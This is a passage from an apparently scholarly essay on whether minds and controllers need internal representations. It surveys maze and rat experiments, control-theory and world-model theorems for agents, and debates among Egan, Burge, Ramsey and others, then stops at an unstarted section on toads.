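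In 2017 William Warren and his colleagues published an experiment in which people wearing headsets walked through a virtual hedge maze and learned where various objects were. The maze contained two "wormholes", which turned the walker's view by 90 degrees and moved them to another part of the maze. No flat map can show such a place consistently, yet hardly anyone noticed anything odd. When the experimenters removed the hedges and asked people to walk straight to an object, they veered toward where the route through a wormhole would have put it. Some people's short cuts even put objects in the wrong order.

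Warren's group concluded that people store something like a network of places joined by paths, with a rough length for each path and a rough angle for each junction. Because these estimates are local, they need not be consistent across the whole network. Their results are strong evidence against a single inner map drawn to scale, but not against structured representation, because such a network is still an internal model. A person can use it to plan a detour when a path is closed, and will go the wrong way if it wrongly links two places.

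### The missing sideboard

Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, deny that the absence of a thing is a reason to posit a representation of it. They imagine someone who always has to walk around a sideboard in the hallway. One day the sideboard is gone, but the lights are off and the person walks the same curve as before. Degenaar and Myin argue that removing the sideboard does not change whether the person's walking involves a representation.

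Some critics of mental representation argue that imagining a thing is partly doing what one does when looking at it. People who picture something make eye movements similar to those they would make if they were seeing it, and random eye movements disrupt the image. These critics conclude that if seeing involves no representation, imagining need not involve one either.

On thinking about abstract things, Degenaar and Myin point out that a piece of iron may move because someone pushes it, blows on it or holds a magnet near it. These causes have little in common, but the movement does not represent them. Similarly, if all the Pope's belongings produce the same inner state, that alone does not make the state a representation. Degenaar and Myin add that people may learn to think by using public symbols, such as words, and later use the skill with no symbols inside or outside the head. Fodor, who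 held that abstract thought consists of operations on inner sentences, would ask what guides the skill when there are no symbols.

The argument succeeds against anyone who thinks that a thing's absence is enough reason to posit representations. But Degenaar and Myin say they are neutral about other reasons, and the experiments provide some. The person in the hallway is repeating a habit, whereas a rat cannot rely on habit alone to reach a home well whose location changes every day, and a displaced ant walks a line it has never walked before. Degenaar and Myin leave room for an explanation of such behaviour without representations, but they do not give one.

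### Remembering a bedroom

Kiverstein and Rietveld (2018), in *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition*, try to explain planning without mental representations by extending Gibson's idea of affordances, the possibilities for action that an environment offers. Someone who means to catch the 17.30 train home looks at their watch, leaves the office, locks the door and takes the usual route to the station. At each step the person is responding to something present, even though the train is absent. On this account, planning is a skilled response to many affordances at once, over a longer time than it takes to pick up a cup.

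A harder example comes from the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro, who imagined revisiting his childhood home in New Jersey and seeing the Jimi Hendrix poster on his bedroom wall. Kiverstein and Rietveld suggest that Shapiro was pretending to do what he used to do when he saw these things, readying himself to act as he would have there without carrying out the actions. They consider the objection that someone who pretends to turn a block of wood needs an inner model of the block to work on. They reply that the person's states of readiness already match what the surroundings offer, so no further model is necessary.

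Some evidence fits the idea of re-enactment. Mark Wexler, Stephen Kosslyn and Alain Berthoz found in 1998 that people did a mental rotation task faster if they were turning a joystick in the same direction as the imagined object. Bach, Frank and Kunde (2022), in *Why motor imagery is not really motoric*, accept that imagined and real actions have similar timing and share brain circuits, but think people mainly imagine an action's effects rather than the movements.

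But even if Kiverstein and Rietveld are right, Shapiro's readiness is something in him that is present when the bedroom is not. They define a representation as a stand-in that can be wrong, and their example of an error is remembering green walls as blue. If Shapiro readies himself to look at a poster on the wrong wall, he seems to have made the same kind of error. Their account is therefore best understood as a hypothesis about the vehicle of representation, in which a readiness to act, rather than a picture or a sentence, stands in for the bedroom. They admit that they have only sketched how it would apply to abstract thought, where they expect that children learn from talking with adults which things to treat as alike. Golonka, an ecological psychologist, concedes that rejecting representations has left the field without a straightforward vocabulary for such problems.

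### Reaching with a rod

*The Dynamics of Simple Prediction* (van Rooij, Bongers and Haselager, 2000) replies with data from an experiment. People stood at a distance from a table and judged whether they could reach an object on it with a rod they were holding. They never tried, so they had to predict the outcome of an action they only imagined. Each person stood where a rod of about 75 centimetres would just have reached the object. The experimenters handed them rods between 57 and 91.5 centimetres long, in increasing, decreasing or random order of length. Fourteen people each made 480 judgements, but the analysis left out two who thought they could reach the object with even the shortest rod.

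The model treats a judgement as the state of a dynamical system, like a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. The shape of the landscape is

*V*(*x*) = *kx* − ½*x*² + ¼*x*⁴,

and its two valleys correspond to the answers "no" and "yes". The ground is level where *x* − *x*³ = *k*, and from this it follows that both valleys exist only when *k* is between about −0.385 and 0.385. Below this range only "no" is possible, and above it only "yes". The value of *k* depends on the rod and on the answers so far:

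*k* = *λ* + (*N*no − *N*yes)*S*.

Here *λ* is proportional to the rod's length, the two *N*s grow as a person repeats each answer, and *S* is how strongly repetition affects that person.

Suppose twenty rods raise *λ* from −1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. If *S* is zero, the person keeps each answer for as long as possible, switching to "yes" at 0.4 on the way up and back to "no" at −0.4 on the way down. If each answer shifts *k* by 0.1, the person switches early, at −0.3 on the way up and 0.5 on the way down.

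People mostly switched early, changing on average to "yes" at 66.9 centimetres when the rods were getting longer and to "no" at 70.7 when they were getting shorter. About 73% of the runs showed this pattern, and about a fifth showed the opposite one. Since nobody measured *S*, the model could have fitted either pattern. But its riskier prediction, that early switching would be more common after long series of the same answer, turned out to be true.

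The model therefore explains why people's judgements depend on the order of the rods, but not why people switched answers near 70 centimetres rather than 40 or 120. The switching point must have something to do with the length of their arms and their distance from the table, but the model's equations include it without explaining it. Someone who compared an estimate of their reach with the distance to the table would show the same effects of order if the estimate drifted after a series of identical answers. Moreover, the rod and the table were both present, so people had to imagine only the reach.

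### Steering a rat by its place cells

Researchers could use place cells to test the replies harder, because they can now both read these cells and activate chosen ones. They could wait until a rat pauses in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, then trigger a sequence that leads to a well other than the home well, around a barrier the rat has never gone around. If the rat still ran home, the sequences would probably not be what guides it, and the case for an inner model would need other evidence. If it ran to the other well by the new route, the sequence would have stood in for a path, and one would need to know where the sequence led to predict where the rat would go.

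Kiverstein and Rietveld could still say that the experimenters had triggered a readiness to run. The sequence should therefore cross a part of the arena that the rat has seen through a window but never entered. Freyja Ólafsdóttir, Hugo Spiers and colleagues did part of this in 2015, when they let rats see food in a corridor that the rats could not enter. While the rats rested, some of their cells fired in sequences that matched the order in which they fired later, when the rats ran along the corridor. If triggering such a sequence sent a rat the right way through a place it had never been, the rat could not be re-enacting anything it had done there.

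## Theorems: must a good controller contain a model?

Experiments on rats and ants test one kind of creature at a time, but some mathematicians and engineers have tried to prove that nothing can control its surroundings well without a model of them. Such a proof would apply to Brooks's robots and Watt's governor too, whatever their designers thought. But the proofs use the word "model" in different senses, some of them very weak.

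### A regulator and the weather

The best-known proof comes from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a regulator that responds to events, where the event and the response together determine an outcome. Suppose someone has to keep a room comfortable, with these possible outcomes:

| Weather | Heat the room | Open the window | Do nothing |
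|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | freezing | chilly |
| Mild | stuffy | comfortable | comfortable |
| Hot | sweltering | comfortable | too warm |

Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*), which is lowest when the outcome is always the same. If the three kinds of weather are equally common, doing nothing produces three equally common outcomes and an entropy of about 1.58 bits. Always opening the window lowers the entropy to 0.92 bits. Heating the room on cold days and opening the window on all others keeps it comfortable every day, so the entropy is zero.

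Their theorem concerns the set *S* of events in the system and the set *R* of the regulator's responses. The simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping *h*: *S* → *R*, which means it always responds to the same event in the same way.

To see why, imagine a regulator that on mild days sometimes heats the room and sometimes opens the window, so that the room is sometimes stuffy and sometimes comfortable. Shifting the balance toward one of these responses can always make the outcomes less evenly spread, which lowers their entropy, so this regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator can vary its response to an event only if the outcome stays the same. For example, it could toss a coin on mild days between opening the window and doing nothing, if both leave the room comfortable. Removing the coin toss would not change the outcomes, and each event would then map to a single response. Conant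 and Ashby called optimal regulators that make such random choices "unnecessarily complex". Such regulators are still optimal, so the theorem does not even show that every good regulator is a model.

"Model" here means only that the response is a function of the event. The rule "heat if it is cold, otherwise open the window" involves no prediction and treats mild and hot days alike. In a place that is never cold, a window fixed open would be an optimal regulator and therefore a model of the weather. Skinner's rat, which presses the bar only when the light flashes, would be a model of the light, so a behaviourist could accept the theorem without abandoning any part of behaviourism. Conant and Ashby nevertheless concluded that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment, and that they had founded a "theoretical neurology".

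### Cancelling a constant push

Control engineers have a stronger result, which Wonham and Francis (1976) named in *The internal model principle of control theory*. Informally, a good controller contains a model of the process that generates the signals it has to track or cancel.

Suppose a boat has to stay beside a buoy while a current carries it east at 2 metres a minute. Let *x* be its distance east of the buoy in metres, and let the motor drive it west at *u* metres a minute. A simple controller sets *u* = 0.5*x*. The boat then comes to rest when 0.5*x* = 2, which is 4 metres from the buoy. A stronger response, *u* = *x*, still leaves it 2 metres away. No controller that sets *u* in proportion to *x* can hold the boat at the buoy, because the motor would be off there. Watt's governor has the same defect.

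An engineer can fix this by adding a stored quantity *q* to the motor's setting:

*u* = 0.5*x* + *q*, with d*q*/d*t* = 0.05*x*.

While the boat is east of the buoy, *q* grows. *q* can stay constant only when *x* is zero, so the boat settles at the buoy, with *q* equal to 2, the speed of the current. When there is no error, *q* stays constant by itself, as the current does. In this sense, the controller contains a model of the current's behaviour. If the current rose and fell regularly, the controller would need an inner part that could rise and fall at the same rate.

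The engineer might try to avoid *q* by setting the motor to 2 + 0.5*x*, which works until something changes. If the motor loses a tenth of its power, the boat comes to rest 44 centimetres from the buoy, whereas *q* would climb to about 2.2 and bring the boat back to the buoy. *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* proves that a controller needs feedback and an internal model to keep working when the system's parameters change slightly.

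Unlike Conant and Ashby's theorem, this principle requires something inside the controller that persists after the error is gone. What persists can be out of date. If the current suddenly stops, *q* is still 2, and the motor drives the boat west until *q* has fallen. People in Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi's experiment did something similar when they pushed against a force that the robot had stopped applying.

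But the principle applies only if the controller removes the error completely, and an animal can often live with a small error. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, noted that engineers had developed formal versions only for rather special classes of system, such as linear ones, and then looked for a more general version.

### Agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked in *General agents contain world models* whether Brooks could be right about an agent that can achieve many different goals. The agent's world has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. Each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is to reach a given state now, on the next step or eventually, to do this for several states in sequence, or to complete any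 one of several such sequences. A goal's depth is the length of its longest sequence.

The theorem assumes that, for every goal up to some depth *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance, though the proof uses only a small set of these goals. A model is a table of the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each other state. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can set the agent goals and see which actions it chooses can work out this table approximately.

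Suppose a robot lives in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70% of attempts. An experimenter asks it to press a green or red button and then try the door ten times. If it pressed green, it succeeds if the door opens at most *r* times. If it pressed red, it succeeds if the door opens more than *r* times. When *r* is 6, pressing green gives a 35% chance of success and pressing red gives 65%, so a perfect robot presses red. When *r* is 7, pressing green gives 62%, so it presses green. From this switch, the experimenter can infer that the door opens with a probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, without watching anyone try the door.

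More attempts narrow the range, and similar goals for the other actions and states fill in the rest of the table. If the agent is imperfect, the switch is less sharp, and the estimate of a probability *P* may be wrong by as much as

√[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))].

For the door, with *δ* at 0.1, this is about 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error in the extracted table still shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

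Richens and colleagues concluded that a general agent cannot avoid learning a model. This counts against Brooks's ambitions for his approach more than against his robots. Herbert only collected cans, so the theorem does not apply to it, and Toto, the robot from Brooks's group that accepted different destinations, had a map. In *Behavior Generation for the Real World*, the roboticists Mengers, Pfisterer and colleagues (2026) agree with both Brooks's advice to consult the world and Matt Mason's reply that a robot should not sense what it can more easily predict. Their robots keep a model but constantly correct it from their sensors, so if a robot has to put a cube in a drawer and finds the drawer closed, it opens the drawer next.

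The theorem does not cover agents that have to meet every goal with their next action. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect behaviour by such an agent puts no limits on the value of any one of the probabilities. The agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, so it would choose the same lever whether the two levers worked 70% and 60% of the time or 20% and 10%.

An agent that pursues a single goal for a long time is at the opposite extreme from a general agent. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much information the best policy for such an agent provides about its world, if all possible worlds are equally likely beforehand. With *n* states and *m* actions, the policy provides *n* log *m* bits. For 20 states and 5 actions this is about 46 bits, whereas the full table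 contains 1,900 independent probabilities. Listing one action for each state takes the same number of bits, so a single goal guarantees only a mapping from states to actions, like Conant and Ashby's.

### Hidden states and partial models

Richens and colleagues left open the case of agents that, like all real animals, never see the whole state of their world. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the proof to such agents, and to agents that act partly at random. The extension requires goals to be stated in terms of what is really the case, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, the guarantee can disappear. For example, in a world where everything looks alike, a perfect agent does not need to know anything. This suits Gibson's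 followers, because many of their favourite examples involve goals about what the agent observes. A fielder who keeps the ball's apparent motion steady is controlling something visible, and catches the ball as a result.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two hidden conditions require different actions in a place that looks the same in both, an agent that does nearly as well as possible under both must have something different in its memory when it gets there. Wehner's displaced ants are an example, since the right action on the same ground depended on whether the ant had already been home. The theorem makes no assumption about how memory works. It is the strongest mathematical support for inner stand-ins in tasks that involve absent things, but the difference in memory may be tiny. Recovering how the environment works from the agent's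 memory requires the further assumption that the memory can predict how well actions would serve a rich set of test goals.

Other results limit how complete a model the theorems can guarantee. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed that an imperfect agent without memory will fall below any fixed standard of competence on some sufficiently deep goal, and therefore derived guarantees for particular transitions. For example, an agent that completes tasks on websites might have an accurate model of logging in but a very poor model of pages it never needs. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proved that an agent needs predictive memory to perform well on average, but also pointed out that no theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. This is consistent with people's failure to notice the wormholes in Warren's virtual maze.

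### The beliefs of a thermostat

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) changed the definition of having a model, which allowed them to prove a theorem about every successful regulator, including the simple ones that seem to have no model.

An observer decides which combinations of the regulator's state and the state of its surroundings count as good. The regulator is successful if there is a set of good combinations that the system never leaves once inside. For each inner state of the regulator, the observer then finds which states of the surroundings occur with it in this set, and treats them as the states the regulator believes possible.

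Suppose a room warms by one degree a minute when its heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when the heater is off. A thermostat switches the heater on at 19 degrees or below and off at 21 or above. The temperature then moves between 19 and 21, and it is 19 or 20 whenever the heater is on and 20 or 21 whenever it is off. These pairs of temperatures are the thermostat's "beliefs" about the room, and they change as a reasonable person's would. Someone who thought the room was at 19 or 20, heated it for a minute and got a reading of 21 would conclude that it was at 21, which is one of the two temperatures the thermostat "believes" possible after switching the heater off.

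Virgo and colleagues proved that an observer can always do this for a successful regulator and never for an unsuccessful one. However, the theorem does not determine which beliefs the observer should attribute. If any temperature from 18 to 22 is acceptable, the observer could equally well say that the same thermostat believes the room is between 18 and 21 whenever the heater is on, and between 19 and 22 whenever it is off.

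The beliefs can also be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one state, so its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues think Beer's circle-catching agents and many similar systems lie somewhere between the doorstop and a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not conclude that engineers should start by building a model.

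### Structure or description

If an observer can describe every successful regulator as having beliefs, then being able to describe a brain this way is no evidence that it contains an internal model. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) separates two readings of the good regulator idea, one as a way of describing an organism's behaviour and the other as a claim about its internal organisation. Virgo's theorem supports the descriptive reading, but only experiments can establish the claim about organisation.

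Richens's theorem supports more than a description, because the agent's choices determine the true probabilities within a stated error. Yet Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The policy specifies what the agent would do for every possible goal, so in principle it could be stored as a huge list of answers. But the number of possible goals grows so fast with depth that no brain could store an answer to each. A brain competent at all of them would have to work out the answers from something much smaller, and the probabilities would have to be recoverable from that. This is a good reason to expect usable inner structure in a very flexible creature. However, that structure could be a map, a network of places or a set of skills, and no known animal is competent at every goal.

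The boat's controller is the clearest case in which a theorem requires a particular inner part. Without something like *q*, the boat cannot stay at the buoy when the motor weakens. But *q* would also settle at 2 if a steady wind were pushing the boat instead of a current. The theorem guarantees that *q* will cancel the push. It does not determine whether *q* stands for a current, a wind or only a setting of the motor.

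## Is content in the brain or in the scientist's description?

If nothing about the boat's controller determines whether *q* stands for a current or a wind, the content of *q* depends only on how people choose to describe it. But Fodor, Dretske and Millikan thought that what a brain state represents is a fact about the state and its connections to the world, regardless of how anyone describes it. This is claim (c), which Egan rejects.

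### What a representation has to do

William Ramsey thinks researchers often skip the earlier question of whether a state represents anything at all. As a graduate student in San Diego in the 1980s, he asked people developing connectionist networks how the units inside functioned as representations. They often shrugged and asked what else the units could be doing.

Ramsey (2007), in *Representation Reconsidered*, posed the job description challenge, which requires anyone who calls an inner state a representation to explain how standing for something is part of the work the state does. Ramsey argued that the detector cells neuroscientists describe fail this test because they act as relays, firing when something such as an edge appears and thereby affecting other cells. Immune cells also respond to particular invaders and set off a defence, and nobody needs to say that they represent the invaders.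 Ramsey concluded that many theories in neuroscience and connectionism contain no representations, although the theorists use the word. He thought these theories were closer to behaviourism than they seem, since some behaviourists, such as Clark Hull, also put inner links between stimulus and response.

Maps and models pass the test. Ramsey compared two toy cars that steer through an S-shaped track. One has protruding rods, and when a wall pushes a rod in, the steering wheel turns away from that wall. The other carries a groove with the same bends as the track, and a rudder that moves along the groove turns the front wheels. The groove works because its shape matches the track's, so a misplaced bend in the groove would make the car turn in the wrong place. Philosophers call such things structural representations. The rat's place cells are good candidates in the brain, because their sequences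 fitted the layout of an arena even after experimenters had moved its barriers.

François Tonneau objected in 2011 that by Ramsey's standard a key represents a lock. Paweł Gładziejewski's stricter definition of 2015 excludes keys. It requires that the structure guide action, that the system be able to use it when the thing it matches is absent, and that the system be able to detect a mismatch. A key fails because it does nothing away from its lock. Ramsey's car also fails, because it cannot detect that its groove is wrong. A rat that plans a route and changes the plan after meeting a new barrier would come closer to meeting the definition.

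Matching structure also does not separate maps from detectors as cleanly as Ramsey hoped. The metal strip in a thermostat bends further as it gets warmer, so the order of its shapes matches the order of the temperatures. The rat's map differs mostly in that the rat can use it for places other than where the rat is. Ward (2026) applies a similar test to command-like states, counting them as representations only if the system can separate them from particular behaviours.

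Even an accurate match doesn't determine what a map represents. A groove that matches one track also matches every river with the same bends, so something else must make it a map of the track.

### Burge and Egan on Marr

Philosophers have argued about this mainly by asking what Marr's theory of vision says. In 1986 Tyler Burge argued that the theory needs states with content about the world outside the head. He imagined a creature whose visual system goes into a certain state when it sees a thin shadow. Occasionally a crack of the same width causes this state, and the creature mistakes it for a shadow. In a world without such shadows, where cracks normally cause the state, a physically identical creature would see cracks correctly. Burge concluded that what a visual state represents depends partly on the creature's surroundings, and that Marr's theory classifies visual states in this way.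 *Content Computation and Externalism* lists five other philosophers who read Marr's theory as one about content, though two of them thought the content depends only on what is inside the head.

Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, accepted that physically identical things can differ in meaning. Her example is a pair of identical answering machines that play the same sounds. On the one for single people, the message is "I love you", and on the one at the Isle of View Hotel, it is "Isle of View". The question for psychology is whether such a difference explains anything. Fodor had imagined a physicist who calls every particle in the universe an H-particle while a certain coin lies heads up and a T-particle while it lies tails up. Egan objected that this classification explains nothing that ordinary physics leaves unexplained.

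She thinks the same of content in Marr's theory. The filter that finds edges takes in light intensities and computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian, and Marr treated this mathematical description as the important one. The filter would compute the same function in an ear, in a brain kept alive in a vat, or in either of Burge's two worlds.

Egan uses a story to explain why people talk of edges anyway. A visual mechanism on Earth responds to edges, and an identical one on another planet, where light behaves differently, responds to shadows. An editor wants a textbook about the mechanism to sell on both planets, and asks its author for a new edition in which the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. Sales on Earth collapse because readers there wanted to know how people see edges. Egan concludes that the word "edge" serves to connect the theory to the question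 its readers started with.

Chomsky went further and argued that nothing in such theories is a representation *of* anything. On his reading, "edge representation" is just a name for a type of inner structure. Egan objects that this would make too many things count as representations, because intelligent systems are full of inner structures.

Marr's book supports both readings. He justified his algorithms by facts about the world, such as the smoothness of most surfaces, and Burge is right that the theory would make no sense without them. Egan includes these facts in the theory, but as facts about the environment that explain why the computation helps an animal to see. The 2½-D sketch is harder for her to explain, because Marr defined it by what it makes explicit, the distance and orientation of surfaces, and gave no single mathematical function that produces it. Egan can reply that talk of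 content often stands in for a computation that nobody has worked out yet. Her reading therefore fits the finished parts of Marr's theory well, but for the rest it relies on a prediction that such computations will be found.

Burge has since defended a much stronger claim. According to a review of his book *Origins of Objectivity* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that the difference between perceiving and merely sensing is a "cut in nature", even though anatomy and physiology show only a gradual series from an amoeba's sensitivity to light to human vision.

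### Content as a gloss

Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025) extends her reading of Marr to all of cognitive science. Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* sets out the three parts of the view: that calling a state a representation does not require a special relation between the state and what it is about, that the same state could have had a different content or none, and that people always assign content for some purpose of their own.

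Egan does not treat representations as fictions, because their vehicles are real physical structures that affect one another. She also accepts that they have mathematical content, which comes from describing the brain as computing a function. For example, if neurons subtract the hand's position from the cup's, their inputs represent two vectors and their output represents the difference. In her view, "cognitive content", such as that there is a cup forty centimetres ahead, is only a gloss, an informal description that people add to the theory.

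A full theory of reaching would also state how the brain carries out the subtraction, and that the stored value normally matches the cup's position. According to Egan, this is enough to explain why people find cups in the dark. If a colleague has moved the cup, saying that the brain misrepresented its position classifies that reach as a failure, which is useful because the theory is meant to explain how people succeed.

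Her main argument, which she also made about the frog, is that scientists choose a content to suit their purpose and nature does not determine it. The book's example is a toad. The cells that make it snap could represent a moving worm-like thing, as Neander held, or food, as Shea's account implies.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, finds this unpersuasive. We can't say exactly what the toad's cells represent, but that doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that the answer depends on our interests. What the cells do, and the system and environment they do it in, already exclude most answers. Orlandi also thinks that Egan begs the question when she says that the same state could have had a different content, because a state in the ear that performs the same calculation as a visual state may not be the same kind of state. And although an aneroid barometer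 can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, it still measures altitude when it is in an aeroplane.

Shea had already answered the charge that content depends on our interests by arguing that causal explanation fixes content, and that every other science uses causal explanation too. Egan replies that too many causal relations are available, and that choosing one brings our interests back in. She seems to have the stronger argument in the case of the toad, because worm-like shape and food both help to explain why snapping feeds toads. But a choice between two candidates is much narrower than a free choice of content, and Egan accepts that a state must track something before a scientist may say that the state represents that thing.

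Egan compares describing a mind to measuring a temperature. The number 20 can describe a warm room, but the room contains no number, and not everything true of numbers is true of temperatures. Twenty is twice ten, but a room at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Similarly, the sentence "it is raining" may describe a person's belief even if the person has no sentence in their head. If this is right, Fodor cannot infer inner sentences from the way people ordinarily talk about beliefs.

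Orlandi doubts that the comparison carries over. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the temperature, but it is unclear what another scale for the belief that it is raining would be. The description also has to pick out the state that makes people take umbrellas, and a realist can ask why the description succeeds. Orlandi's realist answers that the believer really has a representation of rain. Egan would presumably answer that the state tends to arise in the rain and leads people to take umbrellas. Both answers appeal to much the same facts, and the disagreement is about whether those facts amount to the state having content or only make it useful to describe it that way.

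### Finding the vehicles

If content is only a gloss, the vehicles and their computations must be there without it. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, uses an electronic gate to question this. The gate has two inputs and an output, each of which is at either a high or a low voltage:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | high |
| high | low | high |
| low | high | high |
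| low | low | low |

Suppose an electronic gate outputs high voltage when at least one of its two inputs is high, and low voltage otherwise. If high voltage means "true", the gate computes "or". If low voltage means "true", it computes "and", because the output is low only when both inputs are low. Now suppose the inputs come from pressure sensors on the two sides of a robot's gripper. If high voltage stands for pressure, the gate detects whether something is touching at least one side. In a robot where low voltage stands for pressure, the same gate detects whether something is touching both. Shagrir concludes that what the voltages stand for helps to determine what the gate computes. If he is right, and content is only a gloss that scientists add, then what the gate computes is also partly a gloss.

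Egan could say that only the pattern of voltages is real, and that it is the same in both robots. Shagrir points out that mathematical content would then be as much a gloss as any other kind of content. Egan could probably accept this, since the voltages would still explain what the grippers do. Orlandi doubts that mathematical content should be called content in any case.

Brains raise a harder problem, because nobody has labelled their parts. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, describe how neuroscientists look for vehicles. Neuroscientists choose something the brain might represent, such as the start of a signal, and search for activity that goes with it. They then revise their ideas of the vehicle and its content together. For example, they may decide that the vehicle is the timing of a cell's impulses rather than their number, or a whole population rather than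 a single cell. Mace and Roskies conclude that content is part of the theory. They expect Egan's position to collapse into either realism about content or the view that vehicles also depend on our purposes. Chirimuuta, who is more of a pragmatist, suspects in *A “Left Sellarsian” Response to a “Right Sellarsian” Proposal* that the project of explaining content in natural terms is bound to fail.

In the Brains Blog's *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan agrees that a theorist has to look for an "experimental variable" such as a feature of the stimulus. But a theorist can look for activity that varies with a feature without assuming that the activity is about the feature. Astronomers found Neptune by looking for whatever was disturbing the orbit of Uranus, and Neptune would be a planet even without Uranus. Mace and Roskies could answer that a planet has edges, whereas scientists decide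 where one pattern of firing ends and the next begins. This would be a serious objection if correlation with the chosen feature were the only evidence, but scientists can also change the timing of impulses while keeping their number the same, and see whether the animal behaves differently. If it does, timing matters in that brain, whatever anyone takes the timing to represent.

### What scientists mean by the word

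Egan also wants an account of content to fit what scientists do. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) studied how researchers use the word "represent" by asking them to apply it instead of defining it. They sent more than 14,000 emails and advertised the survey online, and 736 people completed it. Of these, the analysis covered 177 neuroscientists, 159 psychologists and 184 philosophers. Each person read short descriptions of experiments in which brain activity responded to pictures, for example of faces. They then rated from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree) whether the activity represented the pictures, carried information about them, was about them, responded to them, processed them or identified them.

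When asked directly, a large majority in all three groups said that cognition involves representations. But when neuroscientists and psychologists considered a particular piece of brain activity, they readily said that it responded to the faces, processed them or carried information about them, and on average neither agreed nor disagreed that it represented them. Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting evenly between yes and no.

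Favela and Machery varied the descriptions to see what affected the answers. The answers differed little between activity in a single neuron and activity in the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. Psychologists were more willing to speak of representation if the region responded only to faces than if it also responded to houses, but this effect was negligible among neuroscientists. Neither group became more willing when the description connected the region to a wider network for recognising faces. When a region that responds to faces responded once to a house, both groups mostly declined to say that it had made an error, although philosophers widely agree that anything that can represent can also misrepresent. Favela and Machery concluded that the concept of representation is imprecise and that scientists should consider reforming it or giving it up.

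In a commentary with the same main title, *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Richmond (2023) replied that this conclusion depends on an implausible assumption about scientific concepts. A simpler worry about the last result is that a single response to a house could be noise, and someone might reasonably want to know what the response led to before calling it a mistake. The survey does fit Egan's view that causal descriptions provide the scientific explanation and talk of representation comes afterwards. But how people use a word cannot show whether brain states have content.

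### Information, usability and use

The scientists may hesitate partly because they use "representation" for several different things. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, distinguish three levels. At the first, a state carries information, as a person's heart rate does about their excitement. At the second, the information is usable, meaning that it bears on the animal's goals, or is in a form that other parts of the brain could easily read, or both. Signals leaving the retina carry information about which object is in view, but not in an easily read form, since the brain has to process them a good deal before a simple rule could extract it. At the third level, the brain uses the state, so that changing it changes what the animal does.

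At a 2024 conference, the group asked visitors to their poster to mark with stickers the level at which they thought about representation and the level at which they published. Some thought about use but published on usability, or thought about usability but published on information, and nobody did the reverse. The poll was informal, but this is what one would expect if evidence of use is the hardest to get.

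In a common experiment on motion, a monkey watches a patch of dots, most of them moving at random, and looks at one of two targets to report whether the rest are moving up or down. In area MT, a part of the brain that responds to motion, a cell might fire 30 times a second when the motion is upward and 20 times when it is downward. A researcher recording from the cell can guess "up" whenever the rate is above 25, and will often be right. This method, called decoding, shows that the researcher can get information about direction from the cell, but the monkey might be relying on other cells.

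To find out whether a decision depends on a brain signal, researchers have to interfere with the signal. In 1990 Daniel Salzman, Kenneth Britten and William Newsome passed weak currents through groups of MT cells that responded most to motion in the same direction, and the monkeys reported that direction more often. In 2016 Leor Katz, Alexander Huk and colleagues compared MT with another region, LIP, whose activity closely tracks the monkey's choices. Silencing MT with a drug made the monkeys much worse at judging the direction of motion, but silencing LIP made no measurable difference. Someone who had only decoded the choice from LIP might have concluded that the decision depended on LIP.

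However, a lack of effect is hard to interpret. In 2022 Danique Jeurissen, Michael Shadlen and colleagues found that silencing LIP on one side of the brain did bias monkeys' decisions, but that the bias faded even though the cells stayed silent, presumably because other regions took over. LIP may therefore contribute to decisions that a monkey can also make without it.

An effect on behaviour does not settle what the cells represent either. Current that makes a monkey choose "up" might be adding evidence of upward motion, or it might just be pushing the eyes up. Researchers could tell these apart by having the monkey report upward motion by looking left on some trials and right on others, and showing it which only after the dots have disappeared. If the current still led it to whichever target meant "up", the cells would be supplying information about motion that the monkey could use in different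 ways. This would also meet much of Ramsey's challenge, because a relay with one fixed effect could not produce that result.

Baker and colleagues think that neuroscience can use all three notions, and that it therefore matters much less which one *really* is representation. They add that one can still ask whether the brain really has the structure that a theory describes. On that question, the experiments on MT support the realist about vehicles, but they don't settle whether the cells represent moving dots, moving objects or movement across the retina.

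### What toads might learn

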